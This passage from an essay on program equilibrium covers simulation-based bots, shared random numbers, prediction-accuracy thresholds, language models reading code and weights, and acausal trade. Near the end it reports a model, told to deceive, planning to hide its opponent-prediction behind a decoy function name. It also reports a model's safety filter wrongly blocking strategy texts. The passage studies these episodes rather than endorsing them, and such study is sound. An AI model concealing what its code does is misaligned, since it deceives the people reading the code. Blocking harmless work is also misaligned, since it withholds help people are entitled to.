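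Unlike CliqueBot, GroundedBot responds only to what the other program does, so an extra space in the code makes no difference. It treats two opponents the same if they cooperate with it equally often. Two GroundedBots with different values of *e* also cooperate, even if one of the values is zero.

GroundedBot doesn't need to analyze how the other program works either. If the other program's move depends on a billion steps with no shortcut, GroundedBot can run them and copy the result, whereas a proof search might stop without finding a proof.

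Nobody has turned "robust" into a formal requirement. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld recalls a game theorist who found this strange. Oesterheld also says it is unclear how severely a program should punish a player who cooperates 95% of the time. GroundedBot is lenient and, with *e* = 0.05, would cooperate with that player 95.25% of the time.

### Running time and unconditional cooperators

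A smaller *e* makes GroundedBot harder to exploit but slower. With *e* = 0.001, a defector gains almost nothing, but two copies need 1,000 nested runs on average. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also criticises the long running times. Filan calls the procedure wasteful because the repeated simulations produce no new information. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could recognise two GroundedBots, detect that every step only passes on a "cooperate", and skip the chain.

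That shortcut does not help when the opponent's own computation is slow. If the other program takes an hour to choose, GroundedBot usually takes at least an hour too, and if the other program never stops, GroundedBot stops only with probability *e*. A time limit would prevent this, but it could also cut off programs that would have cooperated. If *e* is 0.05 and the limit is 100 nested runs, about 0.6% of the chains between two copies of GroundedBot are too long.

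Like FairBot, GroundedBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally. Oesterheld is not sure how bad this is. Against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, defecting is clearly better. But a player may have picked the unconditional cooperator at random from a list of programs. The first always cooperates, the second does whatever its opponent would do against the first, the third does whatever its opponent would do against the second, and so on. The second program therefore defects against any opponent that would exploit the first. If the player picks the programs with probabilities *e*, *e*(1 − *e*), *e*(1 − *e*)² and so on, a constant defector earns 1 + 4*e*, the same as against GroundedBot.

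In an actual tournament, Oesterheld would expect many entries to be simple mistakes and would try to exploit them. For example, one could add a line to GroundedBot that makes it defect against programs that never look at their opponent. He regards such additions as tricks, because what matters is whether the opponent would still cooperate if GroundedBot defected. It is hard to say what "if GroundedBot defected" means when the program does not defect.

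### More than two players

With three players, GroundedBot would have to simulate both of the others. If each run starts two new simulations with probability 0.95 and none with probability *e* = 0.05, the average number of simulations grows by a factor of 1.9 at every level and exceeds 600 at the tenth. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that if *e* is below one half, the whole process stops with a probability of at most *e*/(1 − *e*), which is about 5% here.

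In some games, a program can avoid this by simulating one randomly chosen player. This works in a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who sees a defection can punish everyone at once by defecting. It doesn't work when the punishment has to target the right player. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, two players can each share, which gives all three players 3 points, or be selfish, which gives that player 8 points and the others nothing. The third player is a referee, who can move 3 points from one of them to the other. If the referee simulates only one player and sees selfish behaviour, it can't tell whether that player started it or is punishing the other.

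Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by controlling the random numbers that the simulations receive. Suppose that *e* is 0.25 and a third party gives all the players the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1:

0.62, 0.81, 0.40, 0.13, 0.77, …

Each program looks for the first number below *e*, which is 0.13. Three numbers come before it, so the program treats its own move as the fourth round of an imaginary repeated game. To find out what happened in earlier rounds, it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened lists:

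| List the program receives | Round | What it knows when it moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13, 0.77, … | 1 | Nothing |
| 0.40, 0.13, 0.77, … | 2 | Everyone's move in round 1 |
| 0.81, 0.40, 0.13, 0.77, … | 3 | Everyone's moves in rounds 1 and 2 |
| 0.62, 0.81, 0.40, 0.13, 0.77, … | 4 | Everyone's moves in rounds 1 to 3 |

Only the fourth move is real. All the simulations stop, because each has a shorter list than the program that started it. A program can't detect whether numbers are missing from the front of its list, so it can't determine whether its own move is the real one. It is in the same position as a player in a repeated game that ends after each round with probability *e*. It also has the whole history of moves, so it can keep defecting against a program that defected earlier, or identify who defected first, which GroundedBot can't do.

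Many of these simulations repeat each other. With three players and 20 earlier rounds, running every simulation separately would take 4²⁰ runs, about a trillion, but storing and reusing each result reduces this to 61. Cooper and colleagues prove that for small *e* the average running time is finite with this storage. Without it, the average is infinite, even though the programs stop with probability 1.

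### What shared random numbers make possible

If all the players have the same list, simulation can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than their threat point, as in the folk theorem, even if reaching it takes a joint lottery.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the other two cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

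With a shared list, the pirates can cooperate until someone defects in a simulated round, after which the other two hire lawyers. Both see the same simulated history, so they always hire together. A pirate who defects in some round gains 4 pieces if that round is the real one, and loses 1 if the real one comes later. Given that the real round has not yet passed, these outcomes have probabilities *e* and 1 − *e*. Defecting therefore loses pieces on average if 4*e* is less than 1 − *e*, that is, if *e* is below 1/5.

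Now suppose that each pirate has a private list. Each runs the others' programs on their own list and so imagines a different history. Pirate 1 can take advantage of this by consulting the number just after the one that ends the imaginary game, and defecting if it is below 0.75. No simulation removes that number, so in pirate 2's simulations pirate 1 either defects in every round or never does. Pirate 2 therefore sees defection with probability 3/4, and so does pirate 3, independently. They must cooperate when they see none, because that is the agreed behaviour. Both hire lawyers with a probability of at most 9/16, which leaves pirate 1 with at least

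9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10) = 10.75

gold pieces, more than the 10 for cooperating. If the other two punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66.

Better programs would not solve this. Cooper and colleagues consider every program that uses the others only by running them, on condition that none of them refuses to stop as a punishment. Call the number of levels of simulation inside a run its *depth*. A program can notice what another does at a certain depth only if its own run is deeper. The argument is roughly this:

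1. Let *k* be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches at least 75% of the time, and suppose pirate 1 defects at depth *k* or more.
2. Pirate 2 notices only at depth *k* + 1 or more. For the lawyers to make defection unprofitable, pirate 2 must be that deep at least 75% of the time.
3. But then pirate 2 could defect at depth *k* + 1 or more. To deter that, pirate 1 must reach depth *k* + 2 at least 75% of the time.
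4. This contradicts the choice of *k*.

So without shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates, although programs that compare code can.

Private lists are enough if each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The game with the referee has payoffs of this kind. A selfish player gains 5 points, then loses 3 if the referee notices and another 3 if the other player notices. The two losses add up even if they happen on different occasions, so the punishers don't need to act together. Sharing is then an equilibrium if *e* is below 1/6.

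Simulation can also do more if only one player needs it. Suppose player 1 has $3 and may keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can keep all $6 or return $4. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4, player 2 does best to be greedy a quarter of the time, for an average of $2.25 instead of $2. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, being greedy with probability *q* earns player 2

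(1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*),

which is highest when *q* is zero. Player 2's program simply returns the money and simulates nobody, so player 1 can run it as often as necessary. Exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared random numbers is still an open question.

Sharing random numbers requires some agreement in advance, much as sharing an oracle does. Filan points out that it is not obvious which of the world's many public sources of random numbers a program should use. If the players choose different values of *e*, their programs still stop, but they are no longer all playing the same imaginary game. If they use different lists of random numbers, their randomness is private again.

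The programs in the folk theorem also treat anyone who uses private random numbers as a defector, because such numbers could hide a defection like pirate 1's. Filan thought this rule would be hard to agree on. Oesterheld accepted the point and gave the example of a player who needs private random numbers to choose a password.

### Simulation against proof

Oesterheld showed in 2022 that a program that simulates its opponent can cooperate with one that looks for proofs about its opponent. An example is GroundedBot, which simulates its opponent, and DUPOC, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Let *G* be "GroundedBot cooperates" and *D* be "DUPOC cooperates".

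1. If there is a proof of *G*, DUPOC cooperates, so □*G* → *D*.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, GroundedBot does too, either immediately or by copying, so *D* → *G*.
3. Together these give □*G* → *G*, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof of *G*.
4. DUPOC finds this proof, so both programs cooperate.

To cooperate, CIMCIC needs only a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. Against GroundedBot, step 2 with CIMCIC in place of DUPOC is that proof, so Löb's theorem is unnecessary.

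PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector, but GroundedBot cooperates with probability *e* even then. Oesterheld therefore changed PrudentBot to require only that the opponent defect in that case with at least some chosen probability. If *e* is 0.05 and PrudentBot requires 90%, both cooperate. If it requires 99%, PrudentBot defects and GroundedBot also defects 95% of the time.

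With Oesterheld's payoffs, any two of these four programs are in equilibrium, provided *e* is at most 2/3 and PrudentBot's requirement is no higher than 1 − *e*. Programmers who have never communicated could therefore choose different methods and still cooperate, although CliqueBot would defect against all four. This result applies to idealised proof searches. In practice, GroundedBot usually has to run its opponent's whole search, so it is at least as slow as that opponent.

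### The tournaments of 2013 and 2014

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran an open tournament on LessWrong for programs that could read each other's code. Each of the 21 entries played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against every other entry, with ten seconds to choose. The top three finishers ignored the opponent's code and played randomly, as Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*.

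Glass takes this as evidence that attempts to analyse the other programs failed thoroughly, but luck also mattered. When a participant reran the tournament 100 times, the same three programs came third, sixth and seventh on average. The two programs with the best averages almost always defected. One of them exploited a weakness against slow programs, which GroundedBot shares. It waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that simulated it more than once would run out of time and get no points.

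A second tournament, in 2014, had 11 entries and matches of 100 rounds. According to Glass, its organisers responded to the first tournament by making simulation a built-in function. Programs could no longer read each other's code, but they could run an opponent from any point in an imagined match, under a time limit. This gave them another way to avoid the endless regress, because a program could simulate its opponent in a later round. That opponent might simulate a still later round, but the chain had to end at round 100.

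The most successful entries simulated their opponent to check whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. In 963 of 1,000 repetitions, the same three programs tied for first place after cooperating with each other throughout the final. Simulation may not fully explain their success, because players in a repeated match can also remember a defection and punish it later. The programmer who wrote one of the joint winners thought that plain tit for tat would have done about as well.

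## How accurate a prediction has to be

A program that can run its opponent, or prove something about it, has unusually good information. Most predictors have less, perhaps a track record, part of the code or a description in plain English. Whether that is enough depends on the payoffs, and in the standard games even a rather inaccurate predictor is good enough.

### The threshold in Newcomb's problem

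Suppose the predictor is right with probability *q*, whichever choice the player makes. On the evidential calculation, taking only the opaque box is worth

$1,000,000*q*,

and taking both boxes is worth

$1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − *q*).

Taking one box is worth more when *q* is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. In the forum thread *Newcomb's Problem dissolved?*, one reader argued that no predictor could predict a player who chooses by quantum chance. Another replied that the puzzle only requires a better-than-chance predictor, and that people predict each other that well all the time.

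The threshold is low because the uncertain prize is a thousand times the certain one. If the opaque box may hold *M* and the transparent box holds *m*, the threshold is

1/2 + *m*/(2*M*).

With $500,000 in the transparent box, the break-even accuracy rises to 75%. With $1,000,000 there, it rises to 100%, so even a perfect predictor only makes the two choices equally good.

A predictor can have a high overall accuracy without making it worthwhile to take one box. If 99% of people take one box, a predictor that always predicts one box is right 99% of the time. But it fills the box for everyone, so a player gains an extra $1,000 by taking both. In terms of the five-line program, one-boxing pays when *a* − *b* is more than 0.001, where *a* is the chance that the box is full if the player takes one box and *b* is the chance that it is full if the player takes both. For this predictor, *a* and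 *b* are both 1, so the difference is zero.

Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because the choice cannot change what is already in the box. They hold that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, however accurate the predictor is.

A commenter in the thread answered that the predictor foresaw this reasoning and left the box empty for anyone who follows it. A causal theorist can accept that, because it shows only that it pays to be a predictable one-boxer before the prediction is made, not that it pays to leave $1,000 behind afterwards.

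### The threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the other player predicts your move with accuracy *q* and then makes the same move. Call the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoffs *T*, *R*, *P* and *S*. Cooperating earns *qR* + (1 − *q*)*S* on average, and defecting earns *qP* + (1 − *q*)*T*. Cooperating is better when

*q* > (*T* − *S*) / ((*T* − *S*) + (*R* − *P*)).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 5/7, or about 71%. With the amounts in Lewis's version of the dilemma, it is 50.05%, the same as in Newcomb's problem.

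If the other player has already made the prediction, a causal theorist defects here too. But in a program game, the opponent reads the program after the player chooses it, so the choice *causes* the prediction. If the player can submit only a program that always cooperates or one that always defects, and the opponent reads programs with accuracy *q* and copies the move it expects, then causal and evidential theorists agree that cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7.

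Hardware faults cause too few errors to matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even if every processor fault that Alibaba's tests can catch reversed a player's move, predictions based on a copy would be right about 99.93% of the time, and the game tolerates about 400 times as many errors. Hardware faults would matter only if mutual cooperation gave each player just 0.0035 or so points more than mutual defection, instead of 2. A language model's answers vary much more between runs, but this makes predictions less accurate only when it changes the move. The largest errors usually come from misunderstanding the other player.

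### A single number for similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies two players who know only how alike they are. Each player submits a policy that receives one number, the perceived difference between the two policies, and responds with a move or a probability for each move. The paper concentrates on policies that cooperate when the difference is below some threshold and defect otherwise. Policies that always cooperate cannot support cooperation in equilibrium, and neither can policies that cooperate more with less similar opponents.

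To see how accurate the measurement must be, suppose each player can give up 1 point to give the other *G* points. Each sees the difference between their thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate, because what they see never exceeds 1.

Suppose one player lowers their threshold to 0.9, hoping to defect occasionally without the other noticing. The true difference is now 0.1, so the player who changed cooperates only if the error is below 0.8, and the other cooperates only if it is below 0.9. On average, the player who changed gains 0.2 points by cooperating less often and loses 0.1*G* because the other player also cooperates less often. The change therefore leaves them worse off if *G* is more than 2. If *G* is less than 2, the measurement is too noisy to protect cooperation. It is also too noisy with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0,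 since a little extra defection gains 2 points twice as often as it loses 3.

How much a single number reveals depends on how it is calculated. The paper points out that the binary digits of a real number could encode the opponent's entire policy, in which case each player would learn everything about the other from one number.

### A belief about the other program

Duclaux and colleagues used a richer model, in which each program receives a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each. They adapted DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, to work with such a list:

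```
1  for each program on the list, search for a proof that it
   would cooperate if it knew for certain whom it was facing
2  add up the probabilities of the programs that have a proof
3  if the total is at least the caution level, print "cooperate"
4  otherwise, print "defect"
```

Suppose the list gives a 50% chance of facing a copy of the program, 30% of facing an unconditional cooperator and 20% of facing an unconditional defector. If the program finds proofs that the copy and the cooperator will cooperate, their probabilities add up to 80%, so it cooperates at a caution level of 0.8 and defects at 0.9. Unlike the original DupocBot, it can be wrong about its opponent, and a defector that looks enough like a cooperator can exploit it.

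In the experiment, players chose among the same eight programs as in Duclaux and colleagues' earlier simulations, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The programs learned about each other from one of two kinds of clue. Behavioural clues were based on how many opponents two programs would treat differently, and syntactic clues on how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's. *Transparency* was the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the clue removed, from 0 (no information) to 1 (the program is identified). For example, narrowing eight equally likely programs to four removes one of three bits of uncertainty, a transparency of one third. Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria and repeated their population simulations for every combination of 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution.

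Cooperation appeared suddenly. With behavioural clues and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency:

| Caution level | Transparency needed, behavioural clues | Transparency needed, syntactic clues |
|---|---|---|
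| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling. The exact numbers depend on the choice of eight programs and on the assumption that certain proofs about failed searches are too long to find. If those proofs are short enough to find, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

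Duclaux and colleagues also proved that some information about an opponent's program is useless, however much of it a player has. Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move they like. For instance, if programs can read only each other's first ten lines, a player can keep those lines and change the rest. Whenever players can do this, the only equilibrium outcomes without randomisation are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

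Information about a program can remove most of the uncertainty about which program it is without helping to predict whether it will cooperate. For example, an opponent might be one of 2,000 equally likely programs written in 1,000 different styles, with one program in each style that always cooperates and one that always defects. A player who sees only the style has about 91% of the information, measured in bits, needed to identify the program, but still cannot tell whether it will cooperate.

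### Language models as readers of code

Until recently, a program could use another program's text only by comparing it with other text, running it or proving something about it. A language model can also read the code and predict what it does, much as a human programmer would.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this on 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs averaged 76 lines, and 85 of them used random numbers. A model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. One version of the test removed comments and the strategies' names, and another replaced every name with a meaningless string, to prevent models from relying on a name such as "tit for tat".

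| Model | Original code | Strategy names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The small effect of scrambling suggests that the better models were following the logic of the code. They did significantly worse on programs with random steps, but some of those errors were unavoidable. A program with a 5% chance of defecting in each round will cooperate ten times in a row in about 60% of its runs, so nobody can predict the result of a particular run with more than about 60% accuracy.

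Most of these scores are above the 71% that the Prisoner's Dilemma requires, but the figures are only roughly comparable. An overall score does not show how often a model mistakes a defector for a cooperator, which is the more harmful mistake. The test also measures how well a model predicts a program's treatment of an unconditional cooperator, whereas a player needs to predict how that program will treat the player's own program.

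Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. A match had ten stages of ten rounds each. Before each new stage, each player read the program the other had just used and wrote a new one, which could also read its current opponent's code while running. Some players had instructions only to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive when it helped. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid, in which a player who takes a coin of the other player's colour gains 1 point and the other player loses 2.

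The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs became simpler over time, and most players settled on variants of tit for tat. Programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, because the players adapted between stages instead. In a simulated population, the plain score-maximisers took over in the coin game, while both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

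One deceptive player in the coin game noticed that its opponent always followed the same greedy rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next step, and asked for the prediction to be hidden behind a decoy function called "naive_greedy_move". The finished program predicted the opponent but left out the decoy, so anyone who read the code carefully could see what it was doing.

In a further test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, writing each one without seeing the other. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. However, the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and using tit for tat when in doubt, which would produce much the same result without any judgement of similarity. The test is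 therefore only weak evidence that judging similarity solves CliqueBot's problem with changed spaces.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used o4-mini to write a best reply to the other player's code. The players took turns, so each replied to a finished program, which avoided the endless regress. After each attempt, the model received the scores and any error messages and revised its program.

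In three games where both players always get the same payoff, the pairs reached the best outcome almost at once. In one of these games, a mismatch scores −30 points, so learning programs often settle on a safer but worse choice. The method was unstable in a harder task, in which two players had to stand next to the same food and pick it up together. A few attempts came close to the best possible score, but average performance fluctuated widely and fell towards the end. Since the players' interests never conflicted, these games do not test whether a reader can spot a program that would exploit it.

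### Reading a network's weights

Lin and colleagues had players exchange code because they thought one agent could not usefully read another's neural network. A network may have millions of numerical weights, and rearranging its internal units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does.

*Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) showed that this is too pessimistic for very small networks. In each attempt, a mid-sized language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, received the 1,218 weights of a network that plays repeated games. Asked for the network's move after each of 15 possible histories, it got all 15 right in 34 of 36 attempts. In another task, it correctly wrote out the complete set of rules the network follows in 62 of 66 attempts. Rearranging and rescaling the network's internal units made little difference.

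Both failures in the first task were on the same network, and each time the model listed the correct moves shifted by one place. In the second task, the model once described a network with two internal states as having 36, and its description was right for only two rounds. The model was much worse at finding and correcting a fault. When Crayton changed one of a network's moves, the model repaired it in only 4 of 18 attempts.

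The result shows that weights can in principle be read, even when someone has scrambled them. But these networks have only about a thousand weights, so it does not show that one language model could read another this way.

### Strategies in plain English

In Glass's Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each strategy is a short text in English instead of code. One player, the dictator, reads the other's text and either shares a sum equally or takes all of it, and then the roles reverse. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both texts and decided what the dictator's strategy implied.

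Glass assumes that additional money matters less the more a player has, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. If your opponent shares exactly when it expects you to share, you therefore do better by sharing if its predictions are right more than about 60% of the time.

Nine strategies played each other and themselves, for a total of 81 decisions. Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it, scored best. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry came second and third. Both reward cooperators but take from each other. The coalition takes from players who share with everyone, on the grounds that they support exploiters, while Chivalry takes from anyone who would exploit those players.

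Glass had two other models repeat the 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 78. Another Claude model made eight of Fable 5's decisions because Fable 5's safety filters wrongly blocked the texts. All the disagreements were about how to classify a strategy, for example whether sharing only with "intelligent" players counts as reciprocity.

The figures show how often two readers would expect the same move, which is the agreement that two players with separate readers would need. They don't measure accuracy, because the judge's decision was itself the dictator's move, and there was no independent fact for the judge to get wrong.

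When Mirror plays against Mirror, the text is consistent with both players sharing and with both taking, just as P and Q could both cooperate or both defect. The judge chose sharing in such cases, partly because it associated the strategy with tit for tat. A language model can therefore do part of an oracle's job by picking one of several consistent answers. But as with an oracle, the players are safe only if the models reading their strategies pick the same answer. Models trained on similar texts may tend to agree, but the strategy doesn't require them to.

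### Agents that nobody has observed

In acausal trade, neither agent has the other's code, weights, description or track record. A reader on LessWrong was pointing to this lack of information when they objected that such distant agents have no reason to think they are alike.

We can calculate how much likeness the Prisoner's Dilemma requires. Let *s* be the chance that the other agent is so similar that it will make the same choice as you. If it is not, suppose it cooperates with probability *r* whatever you do. On the evidential calculation, cooperating is better when

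3*s* > 1 + (1 − *s*)*r*.

The probability *s* must be above one third if dissimilar agents always defect, and above one half if they always cooperate. Those are high probabilities for an agent one knows nothing about.

Defenders of acausal trade can reply that trades may be much more favourable than this. If the giver of a favour loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 100, a 1% chance of being matched is enough. But there might also be agents who help only those who would refuse to help them. If their probability is *o*, then *s* − *o* must be above 1%. Any estimate of either number is hard to defend without observations. Glass similarly argues that no strategy is best against all conceivable opponents, because for each strategy some possible opponent recognises it and punishes it.

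Duclaux and colleagues' theorem makes the objection precise. Agents who observe nothing about each other can change their programs without being noticed, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. However, the theorem is about what happens when one player changes programs and the other's program stays the same. Evidential and functional decision theorists think this is the wrong question to ask about two agents who reason alike.

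That reply works for known copies, but it assumes the similarity that the objector doubts. Glass suggests that similarity could arise because people who want the same thing and face the same problem with the same evidence may reach the same conclusion, even if they never meet. But unobserved agents might want different things, and it is unclear how similar their evidence would be.

Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues that such trade is impossible, however good the simulations are. The target is a 2018 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagined artificial intelligences in separate universes that simulate one another and bargain with the simulations. Heinen's argument about perfect simulations is as follows:

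1. A perfect simulation of a universe is qualitatively identical to a real universe.
2. Real universes cannot communicate with each other.
3. So an intelligence cannot communicate with its own perfect simulation of another universe.
4. Acausal trade requires it to observe that simulation.
5. So acausal trade with perfect simulations is impossible.

The third step does not follow. Two things can be exactly alike and still be related differently to a third. You can read a perfect copy of a letter even if the original is locked in a vault. Similarly, the simulated universe runs on a computer in its host's universe, and the host can inspect that computer's memory.

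Heinen adds that observing a simulation changes the host, which then departs from its original path. This is a better point, because the other intelligence would have to simulate a host that is watching a simulation of that same intelligence. Two finite machines cannot both simulate each other completely. But a trader only needs to know whether the other will keep its side of the bargain, and a proof or a partial simulation can sometimes establish that.

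Heinen argues against imperfect simulations because any small error will grow until the simulation no longer matches the real universe. A simple intelligence would also fall behind when simulating a more complex one, so the traders would need to agree on a limit to their complexity. But they could do so only by communicating or by acausal trade, which the agreement is supposed to make possible.

A trader can often tolerate errors of this kind. A weather forecast for next month can be right that it will be cold even if it is wrong about every cloud. Likewise, a simulation can lose track of most events in a universe and still be right about a policy that its ruler follows firmly. On Lewis's account, the timing of the prediction does not matter, so it need not run in step with the other universe. A complex intelligence that wants to trade can adopt a simple, fixed rule for trading, and needs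 no agreement to limit its complexity in other respects.

Heinen's most damaging point is that the traders could never detect their errors. A predictor in Newcomb's problem has a record that others can check, and someone who predicts a program by reading it can run the program to see whether the prediction was right. An acausal trader could test its methods only on agents it can observe, and would have to assume that the methods work equally well on agents it cannot. Because it could not measure its accuracy on those agents, a threshold of 71%, or even 1%, would be little help to it.
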